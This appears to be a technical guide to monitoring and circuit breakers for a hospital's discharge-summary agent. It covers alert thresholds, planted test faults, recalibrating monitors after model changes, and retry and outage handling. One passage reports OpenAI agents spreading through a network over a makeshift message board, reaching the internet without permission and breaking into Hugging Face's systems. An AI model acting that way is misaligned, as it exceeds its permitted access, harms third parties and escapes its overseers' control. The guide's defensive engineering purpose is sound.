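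That rule is slow at night, when it could take ten hours to collect 30 drafts. Google suggests sending artificial requests during quiet periods, so the hospital could request a draft for an invented patient every ten minutes. Google also warns that artificial requests cover only some of the ways people use a service, and that their successes can hide real failures. The hospital should leave these artificial drafts out of the count of real ones.

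An alert should also stop soon after the problem does. With only a one-hour window, it can continue for almost an hour after recovery. Google also requires the burn rate to exceed the threshold over a shorter window, typically one-twelfth as long. The hospital averages only three or four drafts in five minutes, so a 15-minute window would be less erratic.

### Small changes in cost

The cost of single runs varies too much to reveal a small change, but an average over many runs can reveal it. Suppose a summary costs 25 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cents. If the runs are independent, the average over 1,000 summaries has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 cents, so a rise in that average to 26 cents is unlikely to be due to chance.

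The cost threshold should be a rise that matters to the hospital, such as 20% lasting three days. An extra cent per summary adds up to $10 a day, which may not be worth anyone's time. The team should also compare costs for patients with similar lengths of stay.

### Recalibrating after a model change

A threshold that works for one model can fail on another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns from successful runs what an agent's outputs and tool calls normally look like. It adds up unusual deviations across steps and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to one running Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planted faults. On the Llama agent, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy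 runs. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of that agent raised the AUROC to 0.885.

The same monitor's threshold did not carry over to 1,882 agent runs from another research project. The monitor still ranked the runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected only 4.8% of the failures.

Fixed rules seem to transfer better. Dubey also wrote checks that recalculate a total from the tools' results and confirm that the agent made every required call. Without any adjustment, they caught all 110 failures of the Llama agent and raised no false alarms on its 10 sound runs. Ten runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The checks also suited Dubey's tasks, which had totals to recalculate, but much of a discharge summary has none.

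Some model updates disrupt monitors more than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, updated two small open models without changing the monitors that read their activations. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), the monitors' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory), it fell that much in only 1% to 3%. Monitors for private information were the most fragile. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired every monitor that needed it, without new labels.

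A hospital that rents its model usually can't use this repair because it can't read the model's activations. Its claim checker reads only text, which should make it less sensitive to a change of agent. But a new model may write longer sentences or use different abbreviations, which could change the checker's false-positive rate. The hospital should recheck its thresholds whenever it changes the agent's model, the prompt, a tool, the summary template or any part of the checker.

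For the recheck, the team runs the new version on stored patient records and has clinicians label a sample of the resulting claims. The sample needs about 460 sound claims to measure a false-positive rate near 5% to within two percentage points, and about 140 unsupported claims to measure a recall near 90% to within five points. It should come from many drafts, because claims from the same draft tend to share errors.

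The labels are essential because if the team assumed the new agent's first drafts were sound and set the threshold so that few of them triggered an alarm, a worse agent would become the new standard. The team should also check how many drafts the new threshold withholds, since a monitor can appear to improve accuracy mainly by withholding more answers.

### Planted test cases

Measuring recall by reading claims that the checker passed takes a long time. In the example at the start of this section, the checker passes 37,320 claims a day, and 80 of them are unsupported. A reviewer would have to read about 4,700 randomly chosen claims to find ten unsupported ones. At the 2.4 minutes per label that clinicians needed in the VeriFact study, that would take almost 190 hours.

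Planting known faults takes much less work. The hospital copies a draft that clinicians have confirmed, changes one fact, such as a dose, and sends the copy through the live checker. Each copy carries a label, hidden from the checker, that keeps it out of the patient's record, the clinician's queue and the real totals. Twenty copies a day give 600 results in 30 days. If the checker finds 540 of the planted errors, its recall is 90%, give or take about 2.4 percentage points.

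One day's results can reveal a complete failure but not a small decline. Even if the checker finds all 20 errors on Monday, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. If it finds only ten, someone should investigate immediately, because a checker with 90% recall would almost never miss that many.

The hospital needs to vary the planted errors and base them on mistakes that clinicians have found in real drafts, because recall measured on altered doses applies only to altered doses. Dubey's monitors detected many planted faults, but in 30 further runs with no planted faults, they ranked the runs that failed no higher than the healthy ones. Only 11 of those runs failed, and the agents ran at a setting that made their output more random, which may have upset the calibration. Still, the difference is a good reason to keep reading some of the claims that the checker passes. That sample should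 contain more doses and allergies than a random one, because errors there do the most harm.

### Who receives the alert

Each alert should go to the person who can correct the fault, and its urgency should depend on how soon harm could occur. If every alert goes to a shared inbox, each group can easily assume that another will respond.

Review capacity limits how many alerts the hospital can usefully send. Suppose the team that maintains the agent has two hours a day to read traces and each trace takes five minutes, so it can review 24 a day. If it receives 40 alerts a day, the backlog grows by 16 a day and reaches 480 after a month. By then, many of the patients in those traces will have received treatment based on their summaries.

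The team can reduce the number of alerts to review by grouping those with the same cause, then raising the thresholds for the least harmful kinds. It should read every serious alert and a random sample of the minor ones. If 2 of 20 sampled alerts reveal a real fault, about a tenth of the unread minor alerts probably do too, and the hospital can decide whether to pay for more review time. If staff instead read alerts in order of arrival, they can't make this estimate, and serious alerts wait behind trivial ones.

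An alert can reach the right people and still fail to prevent an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June 2026, a security monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity during an evaluation of its agents. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

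A month before the alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. If the on-call staff didn't know about these observations, the activity in June would have looked less serious than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it reached that view with hindsight. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

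The case suggests two precautions for the hospital. Each alert should include earlier alerts about the same agent, tool or target, so the recipient can recognise a pattern. The hospital should also decide in advance which findings require stopping the agent. For example, if the agent reaches a system outside its permitted list, the rule could be to stop it unless a named manager records a reason to continue. The person on call then doesn't have to decide under pressure whether to interrupt the agent.

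Someone also has to respond to each alert. If the first person paged does not acknowledge it within ten minutes, the software should contact a second person. An unannounced monthly test alert will show whether the contact list is up to date and how long people take to answer.

### Alarm rules that software can read

Thresholds are often scattered across dashboards, code and policy documents, where they can become inconsistent. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes putting an agent's rules in one structured file that both people and software can read. The file lists permitted and forbidden actions, the events to log, alarm thresholds, performance targets and the frameworks the agent must comply with. Each version has a number, so an auditor can see when a threshold changed.

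One of Mavračić's example cards is for an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The card raises an alarm if the assistant's confidence is below 0.8, any vital signs are missing or intake takes more than 300 seconds. Over 30 days, the median time until a clinician has taken over and reviewed a case should be 15 minutes, and clinicians should judge 90% of escalations justified. The assistant automatically fails if it issues a diagnosis or prescription, or assesses a patient without vital signs. A clinical governance board reviews the alarms every 14 days.

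Different kinds of alarm need different standards. The hospital's claim flags, with a precision of 27%, would fall far short of the 90% precision target, but alarms from fixed rules about forbidden actions might meet it.

A validator checks each card before deployment and rejects, for example, one that has no automatic-failure events or that deletes logs before the next review is due. It can't check whether a threshold is sensible, so a card with 200 instead of 20 as the limit for runs with disallowed attempts could still pass. Mavračić suggests testing cards with simulated inputs, which could catch this mistake if the test included a day with 20 affected runs. The paper gives worked examples of the format but does not measure whether it prevents failures in practice. Mavračić also wants agents to read and enforce their own cards, but the hospital should keep enforcement in the policy check,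 outside the model.

The hospital's own alarm rules could look like this:

| Field | Disallowed attempts | Late drafts | Unsupported dose or allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software counts | Runs with at least one denied call | Drafts not ready and checked within 60 seconds | Flagged claims |
| Threshold | 20 in a day | 30 in an hour | 1 |
| Recipient | Team that maintains the agent | Engineer on call | Clinician who will sign |
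| Response due | Next working day | 10 minutes | Before signature |
| If nobody responds | Alert the team's manager | Page a second engineer | Keep the draft on hold |
| Recheck the threshold after | A new agent or policy version | A change in the target or in demand | A new agent or checker version |

The last row is the easiest to forget, but the hospital can enforce it automatically. If each rule records which versions the team set its threshold for, the deployment software can block a new agent until someone has confirmed or replaced the old threshold.

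## Circuit breakers: stopping an agent and letting it resume

Some failures spread before anyone can respond to an alert. A circuit breaker is a software switch that automatically stops calls after repeated failures or when a limit is exceeded, then tests whether they can resume.

### Closed, open and half-open

In *Circuit Breaker* (2014), Martin Fowler credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the circuit breaker, which Nygard intended to stop one unresponsive service from disabling every program that depends on it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* shows how such a failure spreads, using an example of ten servers that can handle 1,000 requests at once, with each request normally taking 0.1 seconds. If 5% of requests never finish and each holds its place for 100 seconds, the stuck requests fill the servers and about 80% of all requests fail.

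A breaker has three states, named after electrical circuits. When it is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a limit, the breaker opens and refuses every call immediately. After a waiting time, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise, the wait starts again.

```
on each call:
    if state = OPEN and now - opened_at >= wait:
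        state = HALF_OPEN; this call is the trial
    else if state is not CLOSED:
        return "unavailable" without calling the tool

    call the tool, with a timeout

    if this call is the trial:
        success: state = CLOSED; failures = 0
        failure: state = OPEN; opened_at = now
    else if state = CLOSED:
        success: failures = 0
        failure: failures = failures + 1
                 if failures >= limit:
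                     state = OPEN; opened_at = now
```

Researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training method that interrupts harmful outputs inside a model.

A limit of five failures in a row works well for a tool that has stopped completely, but poorly for one that fails some of the time, because each success resets the count. If half of all calls fail at random, it takes an average of 62 calls to get five failures in a row. The discharge agent reads the medication list about 42 times an hour, so its breaker would take about an hour and a half to open. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts recent failures within a set period, and Fowler suggests using a failure rate, such as 50%. Fowler warns that some errors are a normal part of the work. A "No such patient" error may mean that the agent sent a wrong identifier, and it is little evidence of whether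 the database is working.

### What trips the breaker and what it stops

An agent can also fail by spending too much, repeating denied calls or writing bad drafts. The hospital needs a breaker for each of these failures, and each breaker should stop only what is necessary to contain the fault.

| What trips the breaker | What it stops | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failed calls in a row to one tool | That tool, for every run | A successful trial call |
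| 3 denied calls in a row | The run | A person reads the trace and fixes the cause or finishes the draft |
| $1 spent on a summary, or 10 minutes in a run | The run | A person extends the limit or takes over |
| 10 of 20 drafts held for a high-harm claim | The agent version that wrote them | A test on stored records, then approval by the team |
| $500 spent in a day | All the hospital's agents | A named manager |

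A company that runs agents for 30 hospitals needs one more level, to stop a single customer's agents. If one hospital's template is faulty, the other 29 should keep their drafts. *Why your LLM bill exploded overnight (and how to regain control)*, a software vendor's guide by Bondurant and Deputatova, recommends similarly narrow stops, such as disabling an agent's tools, blocking one customer or cutting off one failing provider.

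The limit on held drafts has to allow for normal variation. With the error rates and fixed rules in the earlier examples, the gate holds about 13% of drafts for a flagged dose, allergy or other high-harm claim. If flags are independent, a breaker set to trip at ten or more holds in a batch of 20 would trip by chance only about once in eight months. A fault that affects most drafts would trip it within about half an hour.

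An automatic trial call suits an outage because the database may recover without any change to the agent. An agent that keeps proposing forbidden calls or writing wrong doses won't improve after a two-minute wait, so a person should reset those breakers after finding the cause.

### When every call succeeds

A circuit breaker that counts only error codes won't stop an agent whose calls all return success codes, even if the agent's output is wrong. For example, if a medication database returns an empty list with a success code, the breaker records a success and resets its failure count. The agent can then write that the patient takes no medication.

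*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that had circuit breakers and 4,286 automated tests. In one incident, a logging fault saved a web server's error page where the agent expected data. The model turned the page into a fluent industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine report. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu selected only incidents in which the automated indicators had stayed green, so the study can't show how often breakers miss a failure.

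The breaker should therefore count a malformed reply as a failure, whatever its status code. Dubey tested a check that compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with deliberately corrupted content. The remaining corruption looked valid, so the hospital still needs the claim checker. Dubey's check also misses loops of successful calls, which the limits on steps and spending have to stop.

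### How retries multiply

Retries are necessary because brief errors are common. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of model calls returned an error. If errors are independent, a run with eleven model calls has a 43% chance of at least one error. With one retry for each failed call, fewer than 3% of these runs would fail.

Retries become a problem when several layers of software retry the same failure. Suppose the tool's software makes four attempts at each call, the agent requests the tool four times, and the hospital's software starts the run four times. One summary can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to read the medication list. If each attempt times out after five seconds, they take more than five minutes in total.

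Retrying calls to an overloaded database makes the overload worse. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later along with the next 10,100, so it now has to reject 200. The excess keeps growing even though users send no more new requests than before. Retries can keep the server overloaded even after demand falls.

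Retries can also multiply inside a single program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines its author's own harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls and handles its errors. One layer ran six rounds and another made three attempts in each, so a single failure could lead to 18 requests.

The best protection is to retry at only one layer. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on Google's practice, places retries immediately above the layer that failed. If the retries also fail, the retrying layer returns an error that signals the layers above not to retry. At the hospital, the tool's software should retry, because this needs no extra model calls and keeps failed attempts out of the model's input. *Why Retrying Fails* shows mathematically that clearing failed attempts from the input before a retry reduces the number of attempts an agent needs.

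Some errors should never lead to a retry. *ChromaFlow* (2026) gives the examples of a missing file and a command that always fails, where another attempt wastes time and money without giving the model new information. The same applies to a denial by the policy check. For temporary errors, Google recommends waiting longer after each failure and randomizing the wait, so that callers don't all retry at once.

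A shared retry budget limits the total number of retries. *Handling Overload* allows three attempts per request, but also stops retrying when retries reach 10% of a program's requests. In a widespread failure, the 10% limit keeps the increase in load to about a tenth, while the three-attempt limit alone would let the load almost triple. The hospital's agents make about 417 tool calls an hour, so they could share roughly 42 retries an hour. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) extends the budget to other ways of recovering, such as replanning, substituting a tool or switching to a stronger model, and also limits the time and money spent on recovery.

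### Twenty minutes without the medication database

Suppose the medication database stops responding at 9:00, when clinicians are requesting three drafts a minute. The tool's software makes two attempts per call, each with a five-second timeout. The breaker opens after five failures in a row and waits two minutes before each trial.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | A run requests a medication list, and the database does not reply. |
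| 9:00:11 | Both attempts have timed out. Two more runs soon request a list. |
| 9:00:45 | The fifth attempt fails. The breaker opens and alerts the database team. |
| 9:01 | Software saves the affected runs, puts their drafts in a queue and tells the clinicians why they are late. |
| 9:02:45 | The first trial call fails. Four more fail by 9:11. |
| 9:12 | The database team restarts the database. |
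| 9:13 | A trial call succeeds and the breaker closes. About 40 drafts are waiting. |
| 9:20 | The agent has cleared the queue. |

Only ten calls reach the failed database, including the five failed trials. It would have received roughly 1,000 calls with four attempts at each of three layers and eight runs at a time.

The agent must not finish a draft without the medication list, because it could copy the planned 5 mg of apixaban from the ward note. If a clinician writes the summary by hand instead of waiting, the software should remove that request from the queue.

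Every draft is in the queue, so no run is left to make the trial call. The hospital's software has to make it instead, by requesting the list of an invented patient and confirming that the expected drugs come back. After a successful trial, it should release two drafts, then four, then eight at a time, because sending all 40 at once could overload the database again. Drafts for the patients due to leave soonest should go first.

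A breaker is less suitable for a database that is merely overloaded. *Handling Overload* calls it a common mistake for an overloaded server to refuse all traffic instead of accepting what it can process and rejecting the rest. If the medication database can still serve three runs at a time, the hospital should limit the agent to three.

### Work stopped halfway

Reading a record twice does no harm, but repeating a booking that timed out could create a second appointment. An idempotency key is a code that the software sends with a write and again with every retry. If the booking system supports these keys, it makes only one appointment for each key, so retrying is safe.

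The hospital's software should create and store the key, because a model may choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key and an extra one after a simulated timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

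If the tool doesn't support keys, the software can check for the result of the first call before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined this check with idempotency keys in two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in the other. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and an ordinary agent might have done better than the comparison agent, which was told to retry without checking and to omit keys.

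The method still lets some duplicates through. A new appointment may take a few seconds to appear, so the check can wrongly report that it doesn't exist. Mansoor and colleagues also calculate each key partly from the time period, so a late retry could get a new key and count as a new action. A key based on the decision identifier and the step, such as "follow-up booking for this summary", would avoid that problem.

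Sometimes the hospital has to undo a completed step. If the agent books an appointment and a clinician then cancels the discharge, software can cancel the booking. When several steps depend on one another, the software should undo the latest first. It also has to record each cancellation, because the cancellation call can fail too. Nobody can undo a text message that the patient has read, so the agent should wait until the clinician signs before taking such actions.

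A saved record lets an agent resume safely. Joshi recommends recording each write before it starts and its result as soon as it arrives. If the software crashes between the two, it should mark the outcome as unknown and check before repeating the write. The record also has to be accurate. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in his harness, the software immediately reported that it had aborted it, but in all three tests the command kept running and took effect.

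Resuming from an earlier step may work better than asking the model to try again from where it failed. Dubey resumed flagged runs from the last step that had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for simple resampling. After a long pause, the discharge agent should also fetch any results that may have changed.

A person who takes over needs the partial draft, the list of records the agent has read, the reason the run stopped, and a record of which writes succeeded and which have an unknown outcome. Without the status of the writes, a clinician who finishes the work by hand could book an appointment that the agent had already booked.

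### When a check is down

When a check is unavailable, it can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets the action go ahead. These terms are confusing because an open circuit breaker blocks calls. The right choice depends on whether a mistake or a delay would do more harm.

| Unavailable check | What the hospital should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check on writes and outgoing data | Fail closed | The action may be impossible to undo |
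| Policy check on reads | Fail closed, but keep a second copy of the fixed rules running | A wrong read exposes another patient's data, but blocking every read stops all drafts |
| Claim checker | Keep the draft unsigned, but let the clinician read it | An error can still do harm after the patient leaves |
| Spending ledger | Allow another $20, then fail closed | This covers about 80 drafts, or two hours of work, with a small possible loss |
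| Trace storage | Fail open for reads and closed for writes without an audit entry | Lost debugging data is tolerable, but an untraceable change to a record is not |
| Latency monitor | Fail open | It measures the service and does not protect any single draft |

Failing closed can turn a fault in one check into an outage of the whole service. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks every tool call. If that model becomes unavailable, the system denies all tool calls until the model recovers. Failing closed also does not help when the check is running but returns wrong answers with high confidence. *Governed MCP* relies partly on a test at startup to detect this.

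Halting a clinical service also harms patients. A patient who is ready to go home stays in a bed that someone in the emergency department needs. If writing a summary by hand takes 20 minutes, an hour without drafts means the hospital's clinicians spend 14 hours writing summaries instead of seeing patients. Tired clinicians also make mistakes in the summaries they write themselves.

Letting clinicians sign unchecked drafts for that hour would also do harm. The 42 drafts would contain about 15 unsupported claims that a working checker would have flagged. If a quarter of all claims concern doses, allergies and similar matters, about four of these errors could be serious. Clinicians might catch some, but the studies of signers give little reason to count on it.

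For a short outage, keeping the signature button disabled seems right. For a longer one, the hospital could let clinicians sign if the fixed rules for doses and allergies still work and every other claim is labeled "unchecked". The clinical safety lead should approve this policy in advance and set a time limit. If the fixed rules are also down, clinicians should write the summaries by hand.

### When one stop triggers another

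One stop can trigger another if the system treats the first as a new failure. In the earlier example, the policy doesn't list the renamed laboratory tool, so the policy check denies the agent's call three times and the run ends. The hospital's software detects the failed run and starts another, which fails in the same way.

A run that ends after five model calls costs about 6 cents at the earlier prices, so the software could start about 15 runs before the summary reaches its $1 cap. Those runs would produce 45 denied calls. The second summary would push the daily count past 20 affected runs, and the engineer on call would start getting pages about late drafts. If another breaker stopped all agents whenever many runs failed, one outdated name in the policy would halt every draft in the hospital.

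To prevent this, the software should label each stop with its cause and whether a restart could help. The label "Denied by policy, do not restart" would have ended the chain after one run. The software should also group later stops under the first cause, so the engineer receives one alert about the policy instead of separate alerts about denials, cost and latency.

Automatic corrections can form a similar loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 endless-loop faults in 47 of them, though the scan could have missed others. The loops often began when software rejected the model's output and sent it back without a firm limit on attempts. The hospital's gate could create such a loop if it kept returning a flagged claim to the agent, so it should pass the claim to the clinician after two failed rewrites.

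An outage can also look like a fall in quality. *ChromaFlow* warns that repeated timeouts can lead an agent to answer before it has verified enough. If the medication breaker opens too late, the agent may write more unsupported claims and trip the breaker on held drafts. The agent would then stay off until a person resets it, even if the database is working again. Opening the medication breaker early avoids this.

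Limits can also conflict with each other. Joshi's harness notified the user that it would keep trying for ten minutes, but another limit ended the attempt after about 260 seconds. A clinician deciding whether to wait needs to see the limit that will apply first.

Testing each breaker separately won't reveal these combinations, and some safeguards don't work at all. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months without anyone noticing. Google warns that emergency procedures often fail when nobody uses them regularly. Once a month, the hospital could disconnect the medication database in a test copy of the system and confirm that the breaker opens, the queue fills and only one alert arrives. The staff who would take over should join the exercise and write a few summaries by hand.
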